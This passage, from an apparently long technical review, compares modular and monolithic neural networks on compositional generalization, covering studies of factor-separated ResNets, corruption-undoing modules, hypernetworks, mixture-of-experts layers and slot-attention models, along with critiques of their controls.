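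The group also trained ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many steps on a few pairs of factors to see whether it would eventually switch from memorizing to generalizing, as some networks do on arithmetic problems, but it never did. Replacing the ReLU units of standard ResNets with a version that lets some of each negative signal through had more effect. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 13 points on four datasets, though it slightly harmed ConvNeXt. Differences between monolithic designs can therefore be as large as some of the gains from modules, so comparing modules with only one monolithic network can be misleading.

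### Separating the factors completely, or only at the start

The most modular design in the study uses a separate ResNet-18 for each factor. One is trained to predict only color, another only shape, and so on. Camposampiero and colleagues adapted it from an earlier design by Madan and colleagues. The networks share no parameters, so errors in predicting color never change the weights used to predict shape.

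Using a separate network for each factor may help because each network can ignore information about the other factors. A monolithic network has to keep information about every factor, and a feature that responds to big cubes helps it identify both size and shape. A network that only identifies shape gains less from such a feature. Separate networks can still learn shortcuts, however. For example, the color network receives the whole image and can use shape as a clue to color.

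The disadvantage is size, since six factors require six networks. The Attribute Invariant Network, which the group developed to avoid this, separates the factors only at the start and the end:

1. Each factor has its own small encoder, which processes the image. In the experiments, this was only the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18.
2. The rest of the ResNet-18 is shared. It processes the output of each encoder separately, using the same weights every time, and produces one vector per factor.
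3. Each factor has its own classifier, which reads that factor's vector and names the value.

During training, an error in classifying color changes the color encoder, the color classifier and the shared part, but not the shape encoder. Camposampiero and colleagues prove this, though it follows directly from how the modules are connected. They want a stronger property called attribute invariance, which means that changing an object's color never changes the network's answer about its shape. They acknowledge that neither of their modular designs guarantees it.

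The table gives accuracy at c = 1. The last column has the best of all the monolithic networks on each dataset, chosen by its test score, which favors the monolithic side:

| Dataset | Plain ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks | Best monolithic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 85.5% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 88.5% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% | 57.9% |
| dSprites | 21.4% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 56.1% |
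| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% | 44.9% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% | 40.4% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% | 39.4% |

The paper's headline figure for the Attribute Invariant Network is a 23.43% accuracy improvement, which is the average gain in percentage points over plain ResNet-18 at c = 1 on the five datasets other than CLEVR. Most of the gain comes from I-RAVEN and dSprites, and there was none on Shapes3D. ResNet-18 is the right baseline for measuring what the extra encoders add, because the new design is built from it, but other monolithic networks did much better than it on I-RAVEN. The Attribute Invariant Network beat the best monolithic network on four of the six datasets, and the fully separated design beat it on all six.

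The other headline result is a fall in parameter overhead from 600% to 16%, relative to a single ResNet-18. These figures are the upper ends of the ranges for separate networks (300 to 600%) and the Attribute Invariant Network (6.4 to 16%). Replacing one network with six adds only 500%, so the 600% seems to be the total size rather than the increase. The saving is much smaller in computation than in parameters, because the shared part still has to run once for every factor.

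Dividing a network by factor helps, but at c = 1 even the separate networks classified fewer than half the images correctly on Cars3D and only slightly more than half on CLEVR.

### Undoing one corruption at a time

Modules can also handle factors that a network should ignore, such as image corruption. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) studied networks that must recognize characters, objects or faces in corrupted images. The images came from EMNIST (47 classes of handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and FaceScrub (photographs of 388 people).

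The networks trained on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colors, a quarter turn or a swirl. They were then tested on images with two to six corruptions at once. The order of the corruptions matters, because blurring a noisy image is different from adding noise to a blurred one. The test had 160 combinations: 30 with two corruptions, 40 with three, and 30 each with four, five and six.

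If we treat each corruption as a factor with two values, present or absent, the training set contains the 1 + 6 = 7 combinations that are the minimum from which all the others could be determined in an additive system. However, corruptions don't combine additively. Images with more corruptions are also less similar to the training images. An image with two corruptions differs from the closest training image in one factor, while an image with all six differs in five.

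Mason and colleagues compared three methods. In ordinary training, a monolithic network learned to classify images from all seven conditions. Contrastive training added a second goal, which was to give the same picture similar internal vectors under different corruptions and to keep the vectors of different pictures apart. The modular method had several steps:

1. A network learns to classify clean images, and the researchers then freeze its weights.
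2. For each corruption, they train a small module that fits between two of the network's layers. The module learns to turn the features of a corrupted image into the features of the same image when clean.
3. They try the module in every position for five rounds of training, keep the position with the best accuracy on that single corruption, and finish training it there.
4. For a test image with several corruptions, they insert all the corresponding modules.

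With one corruption, all three methods were nearly as accurate as on clean images. The monolithic networks were still far above chance with two corruptions and did fairly well with three, but they rarely beat chance with five or six. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training, and it helped most on CIFAR-10. The modular system had the highest average in every group of tests except pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where contrastive training was marginally better.

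Some of the decline would affect any system, since blur and noise destroy information and a face with six corruptions may be unrecognizable. The study did not include a network trained directly on the combinations, which would have shown how much was still recoverable. Lost information can't explain the whole decline, because the monolithic networks also fell short of their clean accuracy on pairs like inverting the colors and turning the image a quarter turn, which are both reversible.

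The modular system's lead is also less secure than the title suggests. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment from three random starting points and based their main results on one, which they selected to give "the most pedagogical results". The modular system's results varied much more between runs than those of the other systems, and in another run it did substantially worse on FaceScrub. This was mostly because the modules ended up in different positions. Two positions could give nearly the same accuracy on single corruptions but very different accuracy on combinations, so the training data was little help in choosing between them. The networks that had to learn whether to use a tree or a chain on SQOOP had the same difficulty.

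In a second modular design, the researchers trained a separate network to remove each corruption from the image itself, then ran the relevant networks one after another. This method did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions, largely because the networks were sensitive to the order in which they ran, but it was often the best method on images with more.

The study's result on contrastive training is useful beyond modular networks. Mason and colleagues measured how similarly each network's units responded to the same class of image under different single corruptions. On EMNIST, this similarity did not correlate meaningfully with accuracy on combined corruptions, and results on the other datasets were mostly the same. A network that has learned to ignore blur and rotation separately may not have learned to ignore them together.

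### What the modular systems know in advance

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that the modular systems often receive extra information, while the monolithic networks receive only the image. The module networks on SQOOP had the correct layout, and Mason and colleagues' system receives a list of the corruptions in every test image. When two modules belong in the same position, it also uses the order in which the corruptions occurred.

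The list of corruptions could help the modular system. A handwritten N turned on its side looks much like a Z, so a network that sees only the picture may have to guess, while a system that knows about the rotation doesn't. This ambiguity can't matter much for single corruptions, since the monolithic networks did nearly as well on those as on clean images. It could matter much more when blur, noise and a swirl have hidden the other clues. The experiment doesn't show how much of the modular system's advantage comes from the list, which could account for anything from a small part to all of it.

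The simplest control would give the monolithic network the same list, as six extra inputs indicating whether each corruption is present, along with their order where the modular system uses it. If the modular system still won, its advantage could be attributed to the architecture. A second control would take the list away from the modular system, so that it had to detect the corruptions from the image. This would also show how well the system might work in practice, where nobody supplies a list. Mason and colleagues ran neither control, although they mention the need for a list as a limitation. They did partly control for another advantage of the modular system, which is that its modules learn from pairs of clean and corrupted versions of the same image. Contrastive training also uses such pairs, and it gained little from them.

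The objection has much less force against Camposampiero and colleagues. Their modular networks need a label for every factor they identify, but the monolithic networks were trained on the same labels and also had a separate classifier for each factor. None of the networks received extra information about the test images, so the labels can't explain the difference between the designs.

The fully separated design did have one extra piece of information, the order of each factor's values. Its classifiers compare the network's output with a fixed vector for each value, and neighboring values, such as two similar sizes, have similar vectors. When the group replaced these classifiers with ordinary ones, accuracy hardly changed on most datasets and was slightly better on MPI3D, but it fell considerably on dSprites. The extra information may therefore explain much of the design's advantage on dSprites,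 but little of it elsewhere.

The separated design is also larger, but size alone is unlikely to explain its higher accuracy. ResNet-101 has nearly 44 million parameters, about as many as the four ResNet-18s that the separated design uses for CLEVR, yet it scored 36% on CLEVR at c = 1, while the separated design scored 54%. The match isn't exact, because ResNet-101 is also much deeper. A better control, which the study doesn't include, would train four ResNet-18s on all four factors each and average their answers. This system would have the same size and labels as the separated design, and would differ only in not giving each network its own factor. Size is hardly a concern for the Attribute Invariant Network, which adds at most 16% to the parameter count.

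The need for factor labels is a bigger obstacle outside the laboratory. Camposampiero and colleagues tested this dependence by removing the labels for color and horizontal position from MPI3D and corrupting two labels in 10% of the training images. At c = 1, the separate networks scored 71%, the Attribute Invariant Network 47% and ResNet-50 38%. The advantage of modularity thus remains when some labels are missing or wrong, but the designer still had to know which factors to separate and have labels for each. Most collections of photographs don't come with labeled factors, so a modular network trained on them would have to discover its own modules.

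## Networks that must learn their own modules

In most of the comparisons so far, a person decided what each module was for. A designer can instead divide a network into modules and leave training to determine what each one does. Most experiments on this use numbers or simple signals, because researchers need to know the true modules to check whether a network has found them.

### Learned modules and ideal ones

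Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how much a network loses by having to find its own modules. In their simplest task, a network receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that specifies one of several rules. Each rule has its own values of α and β, and the correct answer is

y = αx₁ + βx₂.

They used between 2 and 32 rules, and wrote similar tasks for attention and recurrent networks. They compared four designs, which all received c:

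- The monolithic network processes everything together.
- The modular network has as many modules as there are rules. Each module gives an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determine how much each answer counts.
- A variant of the modular network weights the answers using c alone, so x₁ and x₂ can't affect the choice of module.
- In the ideal network, the researchers assign each rule to its own module.

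Here the monolithic network has the same information about each input as the others. This avoids a problem with Mason and colleagues' study, in which only the modular system received a list of the corruptions.

Across about 20,000 trained networks, the ideal design usually did best, and its lead was largest when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn how to divide the task generally beat monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well or sometimes better. The learned modular networks could have represented the ideal solution, so they fell short because training didn't find it.

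Mittal and colleagues looked for two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused. One measure of it is 1 − R × p, where R is the number of modules and p is the share of the work done by the least-used one. Poor specialization means that knowing which module is active says little about which rule applies. They measured this as one minus the mutual information between modules and rules, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. With four equally common rules and four modules, the formulas give:

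| Division of the work | Collapse | Lack of specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules share every rule equally | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, and one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The learned networks had both problems, and both got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules by c alone improved specialization only slightly. The study's out-of-distribution tests used more widely spread numbers or sequences of different lengths, so they show little about how well the networks would handle new combinations.

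### Why modules fail to specialize

Part of the explanation may be that the training data allow several solutions. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that has to reach one of eight objects, which cover every combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colors. The agent's network receives the object's size, shape and color, along with an identification number unique to that object. It has to produce a series of turns, which depend only on the three features, and a memorized behavior that is different for every object.

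Three objects can be enough to learn how the features determine the turns, and four randomly chosen objects are enough 91% of the time. But the network can also learn the turns from the identification numbers, which are useless for a new object.

Jarvis and colleagues derived exact equations for how linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, learn this task by gradient descent. These networks learn patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs, and in this task the same patterns involve both the features and the identification numbers. A monolithic network therefore always comes to rely partly on the identification numbers, even though the features alone would be enough. Modular networks avoided this only when their modules perfectly separated the features from the identification numbers. A convolutional network that read handwritten numbers from 0 to 999 behaved similarly.

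A photograph's background could act as an identification number if it only ever appears with one object. But the proof doesn't mean monolithic networks always fail on new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons, which had nonlinear units and no separate input code for each combination, did very well on them.

### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network that takes a short code describing a task and produces the weights another network uses for that task. The simplest kind stores several complete sets of weights, which are its modules, and adds them together in the proportions given by the code. Redhardt and colleagues' hyperteacher, which generated tasks by adding up matrices, is of this kind.

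In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) used one hypernetwork to generate tasks and another to learn them. For each task, the learner received example inputs and outputs, but not the code or the true modules used to generate them, and searched for a code that fitted the examples. It also improved its stored weights over many tasks.

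They proved that a learner that fits the training tasks perfectly can also solve every other combination of modules, under three main conditions. Every module must occur in training, shared modules must connect all the training tasks (the connected support that Redhardt and colleagues later required), and the learner must have the same number of modules and hidden units as the network that generated the tasks. The required number of training tasks grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of combinations grows exponentially. The proof assumes unlimited examples of each task.

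The training tasks need to connect all the modules because shuffling a network's hidden units doesn't change its output. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The learner may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another, and still solve every training task. But a task that combines 1 with 6 then adds together weights that belong to different units, and the answer is wrong. Adding a training task that combines 3 with 4 forces all six modules into the same order.

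The condition on size will be harder to meet in practice, because nobody knows how many modules a collection of photographs has. A learner with as many modules as training tasks can store each task separately and never find the parts they share. In the experiments, a slightly oversized learner trained better than one that matched the true size exactly. But when tasks only switched modules on or off, the learner recovered the true modules noticeably less well once it had more than twice as many modules, or more than eight times as many hidden units, as an exact match.

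With limited examples of each task, hypernetworks were accurate on held-out combinations of modules, while two monolithic methods, ANIL and MAML, failed. ANIL changes only the last layer for each new task, and MAML adjusts the whole network from a shared starting point. If one module never occurred in training, the hypernetworks did worse than ANIL and MAML. The hypernetworks also did better than these methods in two small grid worlds, where an agent had new combinations of preferences or goals. This is useful evidence because no hypernetwork had generated those tasks. But accuracy fell when a test task combined more modules than any training task had, and the amount of training needed seemed to scale poorly with the number of modules.

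The failure of ANIL and MAML isn't strong evidence against monolithic networks in general, since Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons later succeeded on tasks of the same kind.

### A transformer with a bottleneck

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues gave small transformers similar tasks in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (2024). Training covered 12 of the 15 possible pairs of six modules. The transformer read example inputs with their correct outputs, then had to predict the output for a new input.

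A standard transformer learned the training pairs fairly well but failed on the three held-out pairs. A linear readout could still recover the strength of each module from the transformer's internal activity, even for those three. In Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons, a successful readout usually went with good performance, but here the transformer had the information it needed about the task and didn't use it correctly.

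Kobayashi and colleagues then added a bottleneck that made the transformer compress what it had learned about the task into six numbers. A hypernetwork turned these into the weights of a small network that computed the answer. They trained the whole system end to end, without giving it the true strengths, and it generalized to the held-out pairs.

The bottleneck helped because it matched the way the researchers had generated the tasks. On tasks that weren't built from the six modules, the bottleneck version failed completely, while the standard transformer had some success. The system learned the contents of its modules, but its designers had supplied the rule for combining them, much as Wiedemer and colleagues supplied the overlay rule for sprites.

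A standard transformer could in principle do the same thing. Kobayashi and colleagues show how a simplified transformer could implement a hypernetwork with its attention layers, so the failure seems to come from training rather than a lack of capacity. More variety might have helped, since 12 pairs is very few combinations. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptron inferred modules from examples, but its tasks came from a much larger set of combinations.

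### How many examples modules could save

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) develops an argument for modules similar to that of Belova and colleagues, based on how many training examples a network needs. In its theory, that number grows exponentially with the task's dimension for a monolithic network but stays constant for a modular network whose structure matches the task well.

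The saving has the same source as in the example of six factors with sixty values in total and a million combinations. If a function of several numbers is a sum of functions of one number each, a network can learn each of those functions separately. Boopathy and colleagues' modular networks use this by giving each module only a small projection of the input (a few quantities calculated from it) and adding up the modules' outputs.

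In their proof, they treat networks as linear functions of their parameters and assume, following earlier work, that the complexity of a general task grows exponentially with its dimension. When they fitted this model to results from monolithic networks, they estimated that each extra dimension multiplies the number of free parameters in the task by about 2.5. For the modular case, they assume that the task is a sum of low-dimensional parts and that the network has the same structure.

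To help a network find this structure by itself, they developed a method for giving each module a good starting point:

1. Choose a random projection for the module.
2. Take a batch of training examples and calculate how similar each pair looks through that projection.
3. Calculate how large the weights would have to be to fit the correct answers using these similarities. If the projection is wrong, examples that look alike often have very different answers, and fitting them takes large weights.
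4. Adjust the projection to make the required weights smaller, and repeat.

After doing this for every module, the researchers train the whole network as usual. The method doesn't require knowing the true modules, but they chose a similarity measure to suit each task. In the image experiment below, they also gave all the modules the same weights, because each module had the same job.

The first test was to learn a sum of functions made from sine waves, each varying along one direction in the input space. Modular networks with the new starting points needed the fewest examples to reach a given error. But modular networks with random starting points did worse than monolithic ones, so dividing a network into modules can hurt performance if the network doesn't learn to use them well.

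Even with the new method, the number of examples needed grew with dimension, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training. In a separate test with a fixed number of examples, supplying the true directions worked only slightly better than their method on high-dimensional tasks, so finding the right directions can't have been the only difficulty.

In a variant of the task, each part depended on the distance from a point instead of the position along a line. Another experiment, Compositional CIFAR-10, joined several small photographs into one input, and the network had to name the object in each. The table shows the results for the sine variant and for inputs with six photographs:

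| Test | Monolithic | Modular, random start | Modular, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine variant, error (lower is better) | 1.302 | 0.555 | 0.393 |
| Six photographs, ordinary test | 42.9% | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| Six photographs, new combinations of classes | 42.6% | 45.3% | 49.9% |

The modular networks named more objects correctly in both photograph tests. But new combinations lowered every network's accuracy by less than one point, including the monolithic network's, so there was little failure of recombination to fix. The modules seem to have helped mostly with recognizing the individual photographs.

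The ordinary test is an imperfect comparison because it also contained many new combinations. Six photographs, each from one of ten classes, can form a million ordered class combinations, and a million random training inputs would miss about 37% of them. The task was also an easy case for composition, since photographs placed side by side don't hide or change one another.

### Noise that separates pathways

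Modules can also form as subnetworks of a network that starts fully connected. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) encouraged this by adding noise during training. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a nonlinear function of a different input. Ordinary training produced a network that mixed the inputs and later separated them.

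Adding noise of constant size made no difference. But when the noise grew with each unit's activity, as it does in biological neurons, the network developed four separate pathways. If a network mixes in irrelevant signals, it has to cancel them out later, but their noise doesn't cancel. Separate pathways avoid this error.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a penalty on each connection, equal to the square of its weight times the square of the activity of the unit feeding it. This also produced separate pathways, while the usual penalty on large weights did not. Dropout, a common training method that randomly switches units off, encouraged modularity too, because it removes more signal from more active units.

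The number of examples needed for the pathways to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output depends on only one input, a flexible network has to rule out an effect of every other input, which requires enough examples that are close together to compare. So a network that learns its modules this way still needs the exponential growth in examples that Boopathy and colleagues hoped modules would avoid.

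The researchers tested compositional generalization on networks they had built with separate pathways from the start. In one test, networks learned a bell-shaped function of two numbers from cases where both numbers had the same sign, then had to predict cases where the signs differed. The modular network was usually almost as accurate on the new cases as on the training cases, while a fully connected one did much worse. But in two or three of 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training cases equally well and was badly wrong elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that pathways produced by the noise or the penalty give the same benefit.

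### Choosing small pieces for every input

*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (Pokel and Grewe, 2026) uses much smaller modules. Each layer of a vector network stores a library of "weight atoms", each of which detects one pattern in the layer's input and produces one pattern in its output. For every input, the network searches for a small set of atoms that can reconstruct the input and is consistent with the layer above. The weighted sum of these atoms is the layer's weight matrix for that input. Learning changes only the atoms in use, which should reduce interference between unrelated examples.

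In one experiment, networks learned to reconstruct single handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, then were tested on reconstructing images that combined several digits. In the hardest tests, the vector networks' error was roughly a tenth that of autoencoders, which are encoders and decoders trained together to reproduce their input. These autoencoders had either similar accuracy to the vector networks on single digits or a similarly restricted internal code.

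In a physics experiment, networks trained on bodies moving under one force at a time, such as gravity or drag, then had to predict accelerations under two to four forces at once. A three-layer vector network had clearly lower error than a perceptron, a transformer and several other designs. It even beat a system with a separate, hand-assigned subnetwork for each force.

On one-dimensional signals, a transformer and Mamba, another sequence model, reconstructed new combinations of familiar curves better than vector networks did, but vector networks did best when part of the signal was hidden. Pokel and Grewe argue that hiding part of the signal makes the test fairer, because a network given the whole signal can do well by copying it. The argument is reasonable, but it also weakens their digit experiment, where the networks received the whole image.

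A network can also reconstruct two overlapping digits without identifying them. Vector networks have an advantage when parts add up, since adding two sets of atoms adds their reconstructions. Forces and some of the digit combinations in these tests add up this way, but a cube hiding a sphere does not. The search for atoms also makes vector networks much slower than an ordinary network, which processes each input in a single pass.

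### Mixture-of-experts layers

In large models, learned modules usually take the form of mixture-of-experts layers. A transformer layer normally processes every token, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, with the same small perceptron. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such perceptrons, called experts, and a router that learns to choose a few of them for each token. This lets designers add parameters without a matching increase in computation. Designers don't assign any expert to color, shape or a particular object.

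Designers often add a penalty that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy for collapse. But balanced use doesn't guarantee specialization, because modules can be used equally while sharing every rule. Even specialized experts might divide tokens in a way that doesn't help with new combinations, such as one expert for red cubes and another for blue spheres.

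Boopathy and colleagues expect routing to improve generalization to the extent that each expert can work with a low-dimensional input. In a standard layer, though, each expert receives the token's whole vector, so it can still learn to use shape as a clue to color, like the separate networks in Camposampiero and colleagues' study.

The newer studies of learned modules don't settle whether experts help with unseen combinations. Pokel and Grewe argue that small atoms can recombine more flexibly than whole experts, but their physics comparison didn't include a mixture-of-experts network. Qian and colleagues studied how pathways form in small networks without a router. A direct test would train a mixture-of-experts model and a monolithic one on the same images with the same amount of computation, then evaluate both on combinations known to be absent from training. A second mixture-of-experts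 model, with a fixed random router, would show whether any gain came from what the experts had learned to specialize in or just from the extra parameters.

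## Object-based and dense image representations compared

Slot-based models represent each object with its own vector and use the same weights to produce all of these vectors, whereas a mixture-of-experts layer divides a network's weights among its experts. Most large vision models use a dense representation, with one vector per image patch. If new scenes are difficult largely because of binding, slots should have an advantage over dense representations. Researchers have tested this on single shapes, rendered scenes and photographs.

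### How slot attention works

Most slot models rely on a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It works like this:

1. An ordinary network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch, and adds information about each patch's position.
2. The program draws a fixed number of slots at random from one bell-shaped distribution. At this point, no slot stands for anything in particular.
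3. For each patch, the network computes a score with every slot and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
5. The network repeats steps 3 and 4, three times in all, and the slots settle on different regions.

The slots compete for patches in step 3. If patch i has the score s_ij with slot j, that slot's share of the patch is exp(s_ij) divided by the sum of exp(s_il) over all slots l. For example, with two slots, a patch that scores 2 with one and 0 with the other gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12. In standard attention, each slot's shares add up to 1 over the patches instead, so every slot could attend to the same conspicuous object.

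To make slots correspond to objects, the model needs a training goal in addition to competition, usually reconstructing the image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then uses the masks to combine the pictures. Each slot can hold only limited information, so describing one whole object is probably easier than describing halves of two. On simple CLEVR scenes, the slots' regions matched the true objects with a score of 98.8 out of 100, compared with 60.4 for a network that produced slots without competition.

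Early slot models depended on synthetic images. DINOSAUR later made the method work on photographs by reconstructing the features of DINO, a large pretrained network, instead of the pixels. Some of the grouping doesn't require learned slot components. In *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026) removed all the learned parts from slot attention, leaving a procedure closely related to k-means clustering. It segmented photographs from Pascal VOC about as well as the full method.

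### New combinations within one object

Slots separate objects from one another, but an object's color and shape share a slot. So it isn't obvious that slots should help a model generalize to a new combination of color and shape, such as a blue cube. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) tested this on pictures of single objects.

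On Shapes3D, the models were trained without pill shapes in half of the colors, then tested on reconstructing pills in those colors. The slot model's error was 9.8, compared with 180 for an ordinary autoencoder, and errors below about 20 are hard to see. On dSprites, the models were trained without half of the rotations of a heart. When tested on the missing rotations, the slot model seemed to recognize the shape and its angle but drew the heart badly.

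Montero and colleagues suspected that the failure came from details such as the dip at the top of a heart, which looks different at every angle and appears in no other dSprites shape. They created a new set of pictures from the 12 pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. Nearly all pentominoes have the same kinds of edges and corners, so a model can learn the details it needs for a held-out rotation from the other shapes. A simplified model with a single slot, which only had to separate the shape from the background, drew held-out rotations of four shapes well. It could also draw three shapes that were absent from its training data.

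However, a slot could produce a good drawing without containing a usable description of the shape. A classifier trained to name the shape from the slot's vector was right 97.7% of the time on familiar combinations and 49.9% on held-out ones. Uselis and colleagues had found the same pattern at moderate coverage, where the vectors contained the right information in a form that the classifier couldn't use. Each pentomino test was run only once, but these differences are too large for that to matter much.

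### Three synthetic worlds

Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough comparison so far, in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They rendered scenes of three to six objects in three styles and trained models to answer questions about them. An object type is one combination of all the properties, such as a small rusty-metal teapot. In each world, they reserved 20% of the types for testing and made three training sets from the others:

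| World | Properties | Object types | Types in easy, medium and hard training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | About 154, 77 and 38 |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicles, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colors, 4 patterns | 2,688 | About 269, 134 and 27 |
| MOVi-C | 36 household objects, 3 sizes | 108 | About 86, 43 and 22 |

Every training set had 40,000 images, with an average of 42 questions per image, so only the variety of objects changed. The test images contained only objects of held-out types.

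Kapl and colleagues started from two pretrained networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and trained slot models to reconstruct their features. The dense form of DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors of 384 numbers. The slot form has seven vectors of 256 numbers, or about one fifty-fifth as much. A transformer with either two or five layers then read the image vectors together with the question and chose an answer. The table gives accuracy on held-out types for the DINOv2 versions. In the last column, the five-layer transformer received a perfect description of every object instead of an image:

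| Training set | Dense, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Dense, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers | Perfect descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex easy | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 99.2% |
| CLEVRTex medium | 58.8% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| CLEVRTex hard | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 76.2% |
| Super-CLEVR easy | 60.9% | 60.6% | 68.1% | 64.6% | 93.3% |
| Super-CLEVR medium | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 60.8% | 91.6% |
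| Super-CLEVR hard | 49.7% | 50.9% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| MOVi-C easy | 57.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 59.2% | 96.3% |
| MOVi-C medium | 53.6% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 84.2% |
| MOVi-C hard | 51.4% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 78.8% |

With the two-layer transformer, switching from dense features to slots changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +12.3 points. With five layers, dense features scored 0.8 to 3.5 points higher on all three easy sets, and the two representations were within 0.4 points on the hard sets. All the scores on the hard sets are poor, since a model given only the question could get 41% to 48%.

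The SigLIP2 results were similar with two layers, and slots led by 1.5 to 9.7 points. With five layers, slots and dense features were within about a point of each other on CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, but dense features led on all three Super-CLEVR sets, by up to 4.4 points.

Some of the slots' advantage with the small transformer is unrelated to new combinations. Their largest lead on new combinations was 12.3 points, on CLEVRTex medium, but they also led there by 6.3 points on familiar object types. Slots seem to be easier for a small model to use in general, which accounts for perhaps half of the 12.3 points.

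The number of slots also affects the comparison. Kapl and colleagues used seven, enough for six objects and a background. With 11 slots and the five-layer transformer, accuracy on CLEVRTex easy rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, slightly above the accuracy with dense features. Adding transformer layers beyond five didn't reliably help either representation.

### Computation, sample size and compression

Seven slot vectors take much less computation to process than 256 dense feature vectors. On Super-CLEVR easy, the transformer needed 1.5 times as much computation with dense features to match its best accuracy with slots. With three times as much, dense features were 3.5 points more accurate. On Super-CLEVR hard, they were slightly less accurate than slots even with three times as much computation.

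Slots also needed fewer training images than dense features. Kapl and colleagues varied the training set from 1,024 images to the full 40,000. On MOVi-C easy, slots did better at every training-set size with a two-layer transformer. With five layers, dense features overtook them only at 40,000 images. The variety of the training images mattered more than the choice of representation or the number of layers. Nearly every model did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the more varied easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set.

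In a plain-language summary for ICML, Kapl and colleagues write that slots "clearly win whenever data, training diversity, or computational budget is limited". The claim about training diversity is too strong. On the hard sets, where diversity is lowest, slots led dense DINOv2 by at most 0.4 points with the larger transformer. The evidence is better for small training sets and small transformers.

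To test whether slots do well just because they compress the image, Kapl and colleagues also compressed the dense features to seven vectors in two other ways. With the five-layer transformer, a trainable attention layer lowered accuracy on CLEVRTex easy by 6.5 points and k-means clustering lowered it by 32.6 points, so compression can't be the whole explanation. The k-means result also helps interpret Joy and colleagues' finding, because a method that groups patches into objects may still leave out details needed to answer questions about those objects.

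### When the transformer gets perfect descriptions

The last column of the table is the most informative part of the study for the debate about perception. It reports a control in which the transformer received the true shape, size and material of every object, so no vision system could have given it better input. After training on CLEVRTex hard, the transformer answered 99.6% of questions about familiar object types correctly but only 76.2% of those about held-out types. With two layers, its accuracy on held-out types was 70.2%.

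Part of the failure on new combinations therefore occurs after perception, in the network that uses the descriptions. That network may have learned to treat "small rusty-metal teapot" as a single item instead of three properties, which better slots wouldn't fix.

Perception still accounts for much of the failure elsewhere. On MOVi-C easy, the transformer scored 96.3% with perfect descriptions and 60.0% with dense DINOv2 features. Its score with object-based representations was also far below 96.3%.

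The hard sets for Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C may also contain too few object types. Even a learner with exactly additive vectors would need 33 types to determine every combination in Super-CLEVR and 38 in MOVi-C, but the hard sets have about 27 and 22. In MOVi-C, 22 types can't include all 36 household objects. Kapl and colleagues state that every property of the held-out types occurred in training, which would be possible only if none of the held-out types include a missing object. A pretrained encoder has already learned from other data, so these minimums aren't strict limits. But CLEVRTex hard is the better test because it has 38 types and a minimum of 17.

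### What the slots inherit

Every slot model in the study learned from the features of DINOv2 or SigLIP2, which are monolithic networks. The study therefore compares two ways of representing what a monolithic network has already learned. It doesn't show how well a modular vision system would perform if it were trained from scratch.

The slot models also had extra training. Kapl and colleagues trained a new slot model for 300,000 steps on each version of each dataset, while the dense features came straight from the pretrained network. Some of the slots' advantage may come from this training and not from having a vector per object. A useful control would give the dense features a similar amount of training on the same images. The computation figures also exclude the extra training, since they count only the transformer that answers the questions.

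The study used synthetic scenes, which were necessary for controlling the combinations, and small encoders, including the smallest version of DINOv2. A larger encoder might separate objects better within its dense features or give the slots better features to reconstruct, so it's hard to predict whether dense or object-based representations would improve more.

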